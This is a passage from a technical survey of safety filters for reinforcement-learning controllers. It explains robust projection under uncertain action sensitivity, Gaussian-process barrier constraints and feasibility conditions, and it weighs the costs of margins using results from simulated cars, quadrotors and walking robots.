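In the earlier example, the headroom is 0.2, the true sensitivity is (1, 0.5), the model has learned (1, 0), and the policy proposes (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity error is exactly 0.5, so take ε = 0.5. At the solution, the conditions for a constrained minimum give

a* = (μ − λĝ) / (1 + λε/‖a*‖).

The numerator applies the ordinary correction along −ĝ, and dividing by the denominator shrinks the result towards zero. Here λ is about 0.66, so the correction moves the proposal to (−0.06, 0.8). The division then multiplies it by 0.59, which gives (−0.036, 0.470).

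| Layer | Executed action | Length of correction | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Constant margin of 0.4 | (−0.2, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Robust projection, ε = 0.5 | (−0.036, 0.470) | 0.716 | 0.199 |
| Projection with the true sensitivity | (−0.04, 0.48) | 0.716 | 0.2 |

The robust layer also reduces the second component, which the ordinary layer left unchanged, because a smaller action needs a smaller margin. Its output is close to the correct projection because the true error happens to point in nearly the worst direction for this action. If ĝ had been right, a correction of 0.4 would have been enough.

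The constant margin of 0.4 needs a longer correction, and choosing it requires knowing the true error. A constant margin that covers the whole set must be at least ε times the length of the longest possible action. If each action component ranges from −1 to 1, that minimum is 0.71, and the correction grows to 1.11.

Robust projection also limits how far a policy can exploit the model. In the server hall example, with 0.3 °C of headroom, a true sensitivity of (−0.3, −0.4) and a learned one of (−0.3, −0.1), the ordinary layer let the policy cut water flow by three units. With ε = 0.3, the layer accepts a cut in water flow alone of at most 0.75 units, which uses exactly the 0.3 °C of headroom. As long as the true sensitivity is in the set, the guarantee covers every action at that state, including those a policy would pick because the model underestimates their effect. A margin fitted to typical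 prediction errors doesn't provide this guarantee. The drawback is that the layer now allows a cut in fan speed alone of only half a unit, although a full unit would be safe.

### Directions the data have tested

A single ε treats every direction as equally uncertain. An ellipsoid allows for differences. Let the possible sensitivities be g = ĝ + Pv, where P is a matrix and v any vector of length at most 1. Then (Pv)ᵀa = vᵀPᵀa, which is at most ‖Pᵀa‖, and the constraint becomes

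ĝᵀa + ‖Pᵀa‖ ≤ d.

When P = εI, this reduces to the earlier formula. If the first component in the example were uncertain by only 0.1 and the second by 0.5, the largest acceptable a for actions of the form (a, 0) would rise from 0.133 to 0.182, compared with 0.2 under the true sensitivity.

The difference is larger when the data are lopsided. Suppose the operator of the hall has always changed fan speed and water flow together. The log shows that raising both by one unit lowers the temperature by 0.7 °C, but either control could be doing all the cooling. The possible sensitivities are (−0.35 + k, −0.35 − k), with k anywhere between −0.35 and 0.35, so the margin is 0.35|a₁ − a₂|. The margin is zero when the two controls change by the same amount, because the log shows the effect of doing that. With 1 °C of headroom, the layer changes (−2, −2) to (−1.43, −1.43), which uses exactly 1 °C. The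 layer also changes (−2, 0) to (−1.43, 0), since the fans might be doing all the cooling.

### When no action is good enough

With non-negative headroom, the zero action always satisfies the robust constraint, provided there is no drift. Past the limit, d is negative and the layer has to find an action that lowers the signal for every sensitivity in the set. For any action,

ĝᵀa + ε‖a‖ ≥ −(‖ĝ‖ − ε)‖a‖,

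with equality when a points along −ĝ. If ‖ĝ‖ is at most ε, the right-hand side is never negative and no action qualifies, however large. If ‖ĝ‖ exceeds ε, an action along −ĝ of length |d| / (‖ĝ‖ − ε) is enough.

When ‖ĝ‖ ≤ ε, the set contains g = 0, so the action may have no effect. When ‖ĝ‖ > ε, every sensitivity in the set makes an angle of less than 90° with ĝ, so a move along −ĝ lowers the signal whichever sensitivity is the true one. The layer therefore needs one safe direction rather than an accurate estimate of g.

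In the earlier example, estimates of (0.02, 0) and (−0.02, 0) sent a machine to full reverse and full forward, respectively. With ε = 0.04, robust projection has no solution in either case, which correctly reflects that the sign of the sensitivity is unknown, but the machine still has to do something. Even when a solution exists, the motors may not be able to deliver it. For example, if ‖ĝ‖ = 1, ε = 0.95 and the signal is 0.1 past its limit, the required action has length 2, which may be beyond the motors' range.

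Signals that respond slowly to the action need especially accurate sensitivity estimates. In the spaceship example, a unit of thrust changes the next position by only 0.005, so an error bound of 0.005 on that sensitivity is already too large. The barrier that includes stopping distance changes by 0.105 per unit of thrust at the same speed, so the error can be about twenty times as large.

In their work on actuation uncertainty, Taylor and colleagues prove a version of this condition for any bounded convex set of models. If actions are unlimited, the robust problem has no solution exactly when the set contains a model in which the action has no effect and the constraint fails without it. The proof uses the models that fail at zero action. If none of them has zero sensitivity, a plane separates all their sensitivities from zero, and an action perpendicular to that plane lowers the signal in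 all of them. The action should be just large enough for the worst of these models to meet the constraint, because a larger one could break the constraint in a model that was safe at zero action. The robust problem has a solution for the hall with the lopsided log because raising both controls always lowers the temperature, even though nobody knows which one does the cooling.

Taylor and colleagues build their set directly from data, without fitting a model. Each recorded transition rules out every combination of drift and sensitivity that misses the observed motion by more than

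(L_f + L_g‖aᵢ‖) × (distance from the current state to the recorded state),

where aᵢ is the recorded action and L_f and L_g cap how fast the errors in drift and sensitivity can change between states. The set contains whatever survives all the data points. As noted earlier, this assumes known constants and noise-free data. Taylor and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum.

### How a Bayesian model supplies the ellipsoid

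A Bayesian model starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible sensitivities, and narrows it with data. Take a single state with no drift, independent normal priors of standard deviation s on each component, N recorded actions and measurement noise of variance σₙ². The updated distribution has covariance

Σ = (I/s² + NM/σₙ²)⁻¹,

where M is, as before, the average of aaᵀ over the data. The predicted change under an action a has standard deviation √(aᵀΣa). A designer who wants β standard deviations of protection sets P = βΣ^½, and the ellipsoid follows.

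This handles the case where the ensemble failed, provided the prior is wide enough. When every recorded action has a₁ = a₂, the data shrink Σ along (1, 1) but leave it at its prior value along (1, −1), so the margin in that untested direction depends on the prior. In the earlier example, the prediction for (0.8, −0.8) was wrong by 1.6. With s = 1, the standard deviation there is 1.13, so a margin of two standard deviations covers the error. With s = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.11, as small as the ensemble's disagreement was, and the same margin does not cover the error.

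A Gaussian process extends the idea to sensitivities that vary with the state. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A kernel, k(s, s′), states how strongly the values at two states are related. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, use a kernel that combines states and actions:

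(1, a)ᵀ diag(k₁(s, s′), …, k_{m+1}(s, s′)) (1, a′).

The Gaussian process uses one ordinary kernel for the drift and one for each of the m action components. This makes the mean prediction linear in the action and the variance quadratic, so the margin is β‖C^½(1, a)‖, where C is the joint covariance of the drift and sensitivities. The result is again a second-order cone constraint. The process models only the error in the barrier's rate of change, which is a single number, instead of the error in every state variable.

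Because the drift is also uncertain, the margin isn't zero at the zero action, so doing nothing may fail the constraint near the limit. Castañeda and colleagues derive exact conditions for a solution to exist at a given state. Under the simplest, a solution exists whenever the matrix β²Σ − ĝĝᵀ has a negative eigenvalue, where Σ is the part of C that describes the sensitivities. For a ball, this condition is ‖ĝ‖ > ε. The eigenvector for the negative eigenvalue gives a direction in which a large enough action satisfies the constraint. If the matrix has only positive eigenvalues, a solution may still exist, but the accepted actions form a bounded region, so the layer can't rely on large corrections.

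In *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics*, Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020) learn the full matrix of drift and action effects, including correlations between its entries. They assume exact measurements of the state and normally distributed noise in its rate of change. *Safe Multi-Agent Interaction through Robust Control Barrier Functions with Learned Uncertainties* (2020) uses the same family of Gaussian processes to produce intervals for unknown dynamics, and these intervals shrink as data arrive.

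When the action affects the barrier directly, Dhiman and colleagues set β from the normal distribution, so 99% confidence requires 2.33 standard deviations. At 50% confidence, β is zero and the method becomes ordinary projection. When the action affects the barrier only through a higher derivative, as thrust affects position, the barrier condition is not normally distributed. For this case they use Cantelli's inequality, which requires 9.95 standard deviations for 99% confidence.

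### Tests in which the effect of the action was wrong

Castañeda and colleagues simulated a car with a target speed of 24 m/s that had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind another car travelling at 14 m/s. The model used a mass of 1,650 kg, but the car weighed 3,300 kg, so each unit of braking force had half the expected effect. With an ordinary barrier filter, the car broke the constraint after about seven seconds.

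The researchers added the data from that run to a Gaussian process and tried again with the cone constraint, stopping each run when the problem had no solution. They repeated this for seven runs in all, which gave 189 data points. In the last run, the car stayed safe and behaved almost like one whose filter used the true dynamics. Each decision took 7.4 milliseconds on average on a laptop.

In the intermediate runs, the problem always became infeasible before the car became unsafe. This is encouraging in a simulation because someone can stop the run at that point. A real car at 20 m/s would still have needed a braking command, and the first data came from a run that ended in a violation.

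*Learning High-Order Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes* (Aali and Liu, 2024) extends the method to constraints that the control input affects only indirectly. Aali and Liu require the distance itself to stay at least 30 m, so braking affects the constraint only through the car's speed. They prove that the effect of the model error can be fully separated from the model's prediction only if the barrier's gains are linear functions. In their test, the car weighed four times as much as the model assumed. The ordinary filter let the car come too close, but the robust filter, after training on 119 samples, did not. A second test, on a car suspension with masses, springs and damping 2.25 times their assumed values, had the same outcome.

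The printed condition that guarantees a solution is too strict, because it requires every eigenvalue of the matrix above to be negative when the proof needs only one negative eigenvalue. Subtracting ĝĝᵀ can make at most one eigenvalue negative, so no machine with two or more controls meets the condition.

Both studies apply a single control force. Dhiman and colleagues tested two controls, speed and steering, on a simulated car-like vehicle driving past two round obstacles. The vehicle's wheelbase was 12, but the model assumed 1, which made the steering look 12 times as effective as it was. When ordinary projection enforced the average model's constraint, the vehicle hit an obstacle. When the constraint had to hold with 99% confidence, the vehicle slowed down and turned away. A cone constraint encourages slowing down because a smaller action needs a smaller margin.

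In another test, the vehicle had to pass between the obstacles. Without learning, the margin was so large that the vehicle got stuck between them. When the model updated every 40 steps, the uncertainty fell enough for the vehicle to pass.

These tests show the mechanism working, but each consists of only one or a few simulated runs with a known kind of error. None estimates how often the true sensitivity falls outside the set.

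### Robust barriers in reinforcement learning

The methods used with reinforcement learning mostly model uncertainty in something other than the sensitivity. In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) placed a barrier layer after the policy and learned the unknown dynamics during training. They report that this method kept a simulated pendulum and a simulated chain of cars safe throughout. According to Dhiman and colleagues, it accounts for uncertainty only in the drift and guards against the worst case in a polytope, a flat-sided region.

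Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, point out that Cheng and colleagues' discrete-time constraint suits fast solvers only if the barrier is linear in the state, which rules out round obstacles. Their own layer works in continuous time and accepts curved barriers. It assumes the dynamics

ṡ = f(s) + G(s)a + D(s),

where the designer knows f and G, and a Gaussian process learns each coordinate of the disturbance D. The layer considers every corner of a box that extends two standard deviations in each direction and uses the corner that is worst for the barrier. This gives the margin the correct sign for each coordinate, unlike CAPSULE's printed constraint. Two standard deviations cover about 95.5% of errors in one coordinate, and about 91% for two independent coordinates together, such as a robot's position. A slack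 variable lets the layer violate the constraint when no action can satisfy it.

D depends only on the state, so the margin doesn't grow with the action. If Ĝ is wrong, the process fits the error (G − Ĝ)a as a function of the state alone, and its prediction fails when the policy later takes a larger action there.

The tests included errors in the drift but none in the agent's own sensitivity. In one, a wheeled robot avoided obstacles while an unknown slope changed its speed regardless of its action. In the other, the agent drove the fourth of five cars. The other four responded 10% more strongly to their controls than the model assumed, but the agent's own car matched the model exactly. Neither task produced a violation, with ten training runs for each method, which supports the margin for drift.

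Journal versions of two of these lines of work appeared in 2025. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the one on Emam and colleagues' method, and a paper by He and colleagues cites the one on the controller described earlier, which deliberately tests a backup direction. That controller aims to keep one direction known to be safe, so it uses the feasibility condition as a rule for collecting data.

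More recent layers have generally not adopted the cone constraint. Pan and colleagues' drone filter from October 2026 still treats the effect of the motors as known, and CAPSULE averages over its ensemble, which discards the members' disagreement about the action.

### If the true sensitivity is outside the set

The guarantee of robust projection holds only if the set contains the true sensitivity. For a Gaussian process, the set depends on the kernel, and above all on its length scale, the distance over which the sensitivity can change appreciably. Suppose the only measurement of the hall's sensitivity was taken at 25 °C, without noise, and the layer needs the sensitivity at 27 °C. With the common squared exponential kernel and a length scale of 2 °C, the remaining standard deviation is 80% of its prior value. With a length scale of 8 °C, it is 25%. Assuming that the sensitivity varies more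 slowly therefore reduces the margin to less than a third, with no additional data.

Dhiman and colleagues' 99% is a probability under their prior, so it is reliable only if the prior describes the real vehicle. In the test where the vehicle avoided the obstacle, the prior mean for the steering sensitivity was 1 and the true value was 0.083. With a kernel scale of 1, the prior standard deviation was 0.1, so the true value was about nine standard deviations from the prior mean. The vehicle's success therefore doesn't show that its sensitivity was in the set. In the test with learning, Dhiman and colleagues drew the initial covariance matrices at random.

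The theorem that Castañeda and colleagues use doesn't treat the machine as a random draw from the prior. It assumes bounded noise and a known bound η on the error function's norm, which measures how rough the function is relative to the kernel. The error then stays within β standard deviations for all states and all actions in a bounded range at once, with probability 1 − δ. This could cover a whole run, but β is large:

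β² = 2η² + 300κ ln³((N + 1)/δ).

Here κ is the most information that N + 1 measurements could provide. With 189 data points and δ = 5%, β exceeds 400 even if κ is only 1 and η is zero. Castañeda and colleagues give the confidence level of their simulation but not the β it used. If a designer sets β to 2 or 3 instead of using the formula, the layer is usable but the theorem no longer applies.

All these methods also assume that the response is linear in the action. If the true response has curvature of at most L, the designer can add ½L‖a‖² to the left side of the constraint, which stays convex. Without that term, the worst-case sensitivity accounts for errors in the slope but not for the error from ignoring curvature.

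Taylor and colleagues observe, in their paper on projection-to-state safety, that distribution shift, limited model capacity and imperfect optimisation can all undermine the learning performance that statistical guarantees assume. It is therefore worth knowing what happens when the assumption fails. If the true error is ε + ξ instead of ε, then

gᵀa ≤ ĝᵀa + (ε + ξ)‖a‖ ≤ d + ξ‖a‖,

so the signal exceeds its limit by at most ξ‖a‖. If the true sensitivity in the two-dimensional example is (1, 0.8), the error is 0.8 and ξ = 0.3. The robust action (−0.036, 0.470) then exceeds the limit by 0.14, which is almost exactly the bound. Under a barrier function, only this leftover error enters the projection-to-state bound.

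Robust projection can help even when the model has a sign wrong. In the earlier example with g = (1, 0.5), ĝ = (−1, 0.5) and a proposal of (−0.3, 0.8), the ordinary layer raised the signal by 0.4, and a constant margin made the result worse. With ε = 0.5, far below the true error of 2, the robust layer executes about (0.118, 0.307), which raises the signal by 0.27. This increase still exceeds the headroom of 0.2, but by much less, because the robust layer shortens the action.

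Past the limit, the effect reverses. If the signal is 0.1 too high and the policy proposes no action, the ordinary layer's correction has length 0.09 and raises the signal by 0.06. The robust layer's correction is longer, at 0.16, and points in the same wrong direction, so it raises the signal by 0.11.

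## What do the safeguards cost, and can more data lower the cost?

Margins, ensembles and robust projection all make the layer reject more actions. The policy can lose reward because some of the rejected actions were safe, and it can learn more slowly. The machine can also reach states in which no action passes, and each decision can take more computation.

### Reward lost to the margin

Suppose each extra degree in the server hall saves €2 an hour, and the limit is 27 °C. A safety margin of 0.5 °C then loses €1 an hour if the policy would otherwise hold the hall at 27 °C, but nothing if it would hold the hall at 25 °C anyway. The margin reduces the savings only when the best policy operates close to the limit. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) derives the same trade-off for constrained Markov decision processes, where a larger margin reduces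 violations but increases the reward lost relative to the best policy.

In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron tested each trained policy with its margin multiplied by 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 in turn. They ran 300 new episodes per setting and stopped when more than 8 were unsafe. The last setting to pass has at most a 5% risk of an unsafe episode, with 95% confidence, however inaccurate the model is.

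On simulated quadrotors and a cart balancing a pole, the policies trained with SAC (soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm) passed the test without a margin and lost no return. The quadrotors were close to the layer's limit in at most 3% of their steps. Two running robots, Walker and HalfCheetah, were close to it in 69% and 99% of their steps, because they earn reward for speed but have a speed limit. With the margin in use at the end of training, 80% of Walker's episodes and 28% of HalfCheetah's contained a violation. With the margins that passed the test, these two robots lost most of their return.

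The table shows the two robots before that test. The layer's margin adapted to observed errors during training.

| Method | Walker: return | Walker: steps over limit | HalfCheetah: return | HalfCheetah: steps over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC alone | 4,347 | 87.9% | 10,194 | 98.1% |
| SAC with layer | 2,540 | 2.4% | 2,710 | 0.0% |
| SAC with reward penalty | 2,697 | 0.0% | 2,751 | 0.0% |

The penalty method lost almost as much return as the layer, so most of the loss in this table comes from obeying the speed limit. The reward losses in *GUARD* also combine the effects of the constraint and the layer, so they can't be attributed to the layer alone. When Kushwaha and Biron kept the margin at its original calibrated value, violations rose to 31.9% of steps on Walker and 72.3% on HalfCheetah.

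A safeguard can also exclude very little of the safe set. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) trains a network to estimate this set, the states from which a machine can still avoid disk-shaped obstacles. Without a conservative training condition, the network missed 0.69% of the safe set and had a 0.14% collision rate. With the condition, it missed only about 0.2 percentage points more of the set.

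### When no action passes

Let each action component range from −1 to 1, and let A = Σ|ĝᵢ| be the largest fall in the signal that the model expects one action to produce. With margin m and estimated drift b̂, an acceptable action exists only if

d ≥ m + b̂ − A.

In the server hall, ĝ = (−0.3, −0.4) gives A = 0.7 °C. If the servers add 0.3 °C per step, a layer without a margin can find an acceptable action until the hall is 0.4 °C over its limit. With a margin of 0.5 °C, it finds none once the hall is within 0.1 °C of the limit. The layer corrects actions to leave 0.5 °C of headroom, so one prediction error of more than 0.4 °C is enough to leave it with no acceptable action at the next step.

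Kushwaha and Biron calculate the ratio A/m before training and treat a value below 2 as a warning. Their two navigation tasks had ratios of 1.38 and 0.91, and only the second failed. In their margin tests, all ten cart-pole policies trained with PPO failed at the first setting because the large margin made the constraints impossible to satisfy together. All ten passed when the researchers tried the margins in a different order.

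Better data can't make an actuator stronger. The thrust of the simulated quadrotors could vary by only 10% around the level needed to hover, so 5% of extra weight used up half that range. On the three-dimensional tasks, every episode with the extra weight contained a violation. Replacing the learned model with a physical one, whose errors were 10 to 1,000 times smaller, made almost no difference. Kushwaha and Biron blame the extra weight and the actuation limit. However, the physical model also used the original weight, so the test doesn't show whether a model with the new weight would have helped.

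When no action passes the check, the layer still has to output one. It can relax the constraint with a slack variable, as in CAPSULE. *V-OCBF* (2025) adds the square of the slack to the objective and reports that the slack stayed close to zero, because the method accounts for actuator limits when it learns the barrier. A squared penalty leaves a small shortfall even when the constraint can be fully met. Kushwaha and Biron avoid this with a linear penalty, which gives zero slack whenever possible if its weight k is large enough. If the barrier value has to rise by v and each unit of correction raises it by q, k must exceed 2v/q². For v = q = 0.1, that is 20.

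Slack in the constraints allows a violation when no valid action exists. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) softened their filter's constraints this way in *Safety Filtering While Training*. Training became more efficient but included a small number of violations. None occurred during evaluation with the filter.

The other option is a fallback controller. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) switches to the policy that is safest according to a learned safety estimate, and adjusts the switching threshold as errors appear. It doesn't assume that this policy is safe on the real system. Its guarantee limits the average rate of actions that are unsafe according to the learned estimate, so dangerous actions can be left out of that rate if the estimate is wrong.

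### Slower learning

Researchers disagree about whether a safety filter must reduce a policy's performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that hard constraints during training need not limit final performance, contrary to what it describes as the common view. The proof requires a sufficiently permissive filter, and every safety margin makes a filter less permissive.

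Learning can also fail when a good solution exists. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) shows that projection generally disrupts Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action, although a simple change to the method solves the problem. Four of Kushwaha and Biron's ten cart-pole runs failed, including the stalled run described earlier. The failed runs had returns of 8 to 32, compared with about 136 for the others. Penalizing corrections with a weight of 0.3 rescued all four, but with a weight of 1, one recovered only partially.

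### Computation

The decision times given earlier, from 0.8 milliseconds for the closed-form layer to 7.4 for a cone program, would all fit within the 10 milliseconds available to a machine that makes 100 decisions a second. An ensemble of K models needs K predictions, which can run in parallel. If every member has to approve the action, the layer has K constraints instead of one and must solve a quadratic program.

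The heavy computation comes during training. Some methods differentiate through the projection so that the policy's updates account for the correction. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf and colleagues found that on a simple navigation task this took about 3.6 times as long as treating the layer as part of the environment, and on a quadrotor about 12 times as long. *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (2023) also found a large overhead, without significantly better returns than methods that need less computation.

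### The data trap

More data should reduce the model's error and allow a smaller margin, but a cautious layer prevents the machine from collecting the most useful data. Suppose an engineer estimates one sensitivity by varying the action by ±a in N trials with measurement noise σ. The standard error is

σ / (a√N).

If the layer limits the variation to a tenth of its former size, the same accuracy takes 100 times as many trials. In the earlier example, robust projection halved the permitted cut in fan speed, so learning the fans' effect from the largest permitted cuts would take four times as many trials. If the layer rejects every action whose effect is too uncertain, the machine never tries those actions, and their effects remain uncertain unless the model can generalise from nearby data.

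Kushwaha and Biron show how much varied actions matter when fitting a model. They first fitted their quadrotor model to flights by a trained policy with a little random noise, so only about 3% of the variation in the actions was independent of the state. The estimated effects of the four motors on vertical speed were wrong by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%, so the last had the wrong sign. The margin still covered close to the intended 95% of errors near the policy that collected the data.

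With 15 times as much noise, the model's errors in estimating the motors' effects fell to between −25% and +12%. For the policies least like the original one, the margin's coverage rose from 17–52% to 83–98%. Recalibrating the margin on a new policy's flights without refitting the model also restored coverage, but made the margins 5 to 13 times larger. Varied data can therefore improve safety with smaller margins than recalibration alone, but collecting them requires the large random actions that a cautious layer would remove. The stronger noise also made rare diverging flights more likely.

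After the same change, the margin still covered only 64% and 53% of errors on the running robots. Kushwaha and Biron suspect that their model's features cannot represent contact with the ground. If so, more data would not be enough.

### How Dyna-SAuR loosens its filter

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, try to escape the trap by starting with a restrictive filter and relaxing it as the model improves. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, uses an ensemble of seven networks to predict the next state. It separates the ensemble's aleatoric uncertainty from its epistemic uncertainty and measures the latter as an entropy H(s, a), which is higher when the members disagree more. The certain set contains the state-action pairs for which

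H(s, a) ≤ H_max.

A rule based on the model's training data sets the threshold H_max.

The filter is a projection layer, but a neural network learns its constraint directly instead of deriving it from a sensitivity estimate. For each state, the network outputs a vector u with length between 0 and 1. The layer then finds the nearest action that satisfies

nᵀa ≥ τ, where n = u/‖u‖ and τ = (2‖u‖ − 1) Σ|nᵢ|.

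The direction of u determines which side of the boundary is acceptable, and its length determines how much the filter rejects. With u = (0.3, 0.4), τ is zero and the filter rejects half of the action square. With u = (0.48, 0.64), τ is 0.84, and the filter moves a proposal of (0.2, 0.3) to about (0.49, 0.68). Some action always satisfies the constraint, so the projection always has a solution. But if failure is unavoidable from the current state, that action is no safer than the others.

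The filter network trains entirely inside the learned model. It receives a reward of 1 for each step that is both safe and in the certain set. Leaving the safe region or the certain set ends the imagined run with a reward of −100, so uncertainty counts as a failure. A penalty on ‖u‖ discourages the network from rejecting more than necessary.

The full cycle has four steps:

1. Train the ensemble on all the real data collected so far.
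2. Train a new filter in the model until it stops extending the imagined runs.
3. Train a new policy behind this filter, using imagined data and 40,000 steps on the real system, with a penalty for corrections.
4. Add the real transitions to the data and start again.

The new data should enlarge the certain set, so that the next filter can accept more actions. The method relies on random exploration, and on rewards that draw the policy towards the edge of the certain set, rather than actively seeking out uncertain actions.

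### Results on CartPole and Walker

Both tasks were simulations, and each method had ten training runs. In CartPole, the cart had to reach a position of 4.1 on a track that ended at 4.8, without the pole tilting more than 0.42 radians. Walker had to move forward while keeping its height and tilt within limits. The baselines were PPO-Lagrangian, which penalises expected cost; DH-RL, which learns a similar filter by interacting with the environment; and Infoprop-Dyna, which uses a learned model but no safety mechanism.

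On CartPole, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per training run and had the highest return of the safe methods. On Walker, its return was about the same as PPO-Lagrangian's. Infoprop-Dyna had higher returns than Dyna-SAuR on both tasks, although Eisele and colleagues plot the returns without listing the numbers. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than any baseline.

The certain set grew substantially on CartPole, and the return rose with it. On Walker, the set grew less and the return stagnated. Eisele and colleagues take this as a sign that the method has difficulty expanding the certain set when the state has many dimensions.

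Their ablations changed three parts of the filter's training. Learning n and τ directly, without the vector u, prevented the filter from becoming reliable. Removing the penalty on ‖u‖ kept the CartPole filter safe but lowered the return. Removing the extra imagined runs that started just before earlier failures or in high-return states increased failures. None of the ablations varied H_max, so they don't show how much the uncertainty limit lowers the return or how many failures it prevents.

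Eisele and colleagues also checked whether the model was accurate inside the certain set. For the first five models of one CartPole run, they compared predicted and true next states on two grids of 6,561 states each, with 32 random actions per state. Every state-action pair in the certain set had an error below 0.01, and the accurately modelled region was considerably larger than the certain set. Because the actions varied, the check also provides some evidence about the sensitivity. If the response is nearly linear and all the actions at a state are in the certain set, the earlier bound limits the sensitivity error to about 0.017. The paper has no such check for Walker, whose contacts with the ground are harder to model.

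### What Dyna-SAuR needs and how it can fail

To learn an accurate local model, the method needs 30,000 initial steps for CartPole and 4 million for Walker, as many as in 100 cycles of real training. Eisele and colleagues explain that the Walker data must cover six action components densely. They collected both datasets with a stabilising controller, adding noise to its actions and replacing every second action with a random one. They applied no safety constraints during this collection, and their failure counts exclude it. The baselines received equivalent data or the same number of uncounted steps, so the comparison is reasonable, but the total number of failures could be much higher than the counts show. A physical walking robot could hardly collect such data without falling.

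The filter is safe only to the extent that the model is accurate throughout the certain set. If all the ensemble's members shared an error, the entropy would stay low and the filter could guide the machine into danger. Because the threshold depends on the model's own training data, disagreement that is too small everywhere may do little harm. But no threshold can correct for disagreement that falls as the error rises, as it did on Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor. Dyna-SAuR adds failures to its data and retrains, but only after they have happened.

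### The size of the correction as a diagnostic

An operator can track how much the layer changes the policy's actions. Let Rᵢ be the full range of action component i, and m here the number of components. The normalised correction is

z = √[(1/m) Σ((μᵢ − a*ᵢ)/Rᵢ)²].

The measure is 0 if the layer changes nothing and 1 if the layer moves every component of the action from one end of its range to the other, assuming proposed actions stay within the range. Dividing by the range makes actions with different units comparable.

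A high average z shows that the policy and the layer often disagree, but not which of them is wrong. The policy may propose unsafe actions, the margin may be too large, or the estimated sensitivity may be close to zero. A low z doesn't show that the machine is safe. In the worked example with two action components, z was 0.14 without a margin and 0.25 with robust projection, but only the layer without a margin caused a violation.

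Markgraf and colleagues counted interventions instead of measuring their size. Their safe action sets came from known dynamics, so errors in the layers' models did not cause the interventions. The table shows how penalizing corrections changed the results of one algorithm, TD3.

| Task | Interventions: no penalty | Interventions: penalty | Return: no penalty | Return: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
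| Quadrotor | 194 | 46 | −49.4 | −42.8 |
| Building energy | 17 | 0 | −16.1 | −20.9 |
| Navigation | 84 | 97 | −34.2 | −48.1 |

The returns varied widely between runs, but the way the policy had learned clearly made a large difference to how often the same layer intervened. In the building task, the policy never triggered an intervention but still earned less on average, perhaps because it had become too cautious.

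Small corrections can also be essential. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a quadrotor policy trained with a projection layer slightly broke its height limit when the researchers switched the layer off. By contrast, Kushwaha and Biron's quadrotor policies were unsafe in at most 2.1% of episodes on any task without their filter.

The diagnostic is more useful alongside the true headroom measured after each action. If z is high and the corrected actions leave much more headroom than the margin requires, the layer is probably too cautious. If z is high and they leave less than the margin requires, the model is underestimating the signal. If violations occur while z is close to zero, the layer is failing to detect unsafe actions.
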